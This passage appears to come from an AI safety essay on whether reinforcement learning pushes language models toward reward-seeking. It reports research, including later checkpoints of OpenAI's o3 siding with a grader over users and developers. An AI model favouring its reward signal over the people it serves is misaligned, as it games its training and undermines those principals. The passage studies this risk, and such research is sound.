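The measured dimensions come from existing models, many of them small, and models trained with more reinforcement learning could differ. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that the persona a model acquires from instruction training may not be stable under more reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate if there is enough variety, even if it was very improbable at the start. Højmark and colleagues found a related trend in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader.

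These results are a good reason not to assume that a persona space with ten or twenty main directions will describe the goals of future systems, but they do not support the idea of a random goal. A steady movement towards reward-seeking is a shift in the average of the distribution, and it would be dangerous whether the space had ten dimensions or ten thousand. Researchers can repeat the persona measurements on each new model, but a forecast for version (a) or (b) would also require repeating the same training run many times with different seeds and data, and a way to measure the resulting goals. No one has yet done this with a large language model.
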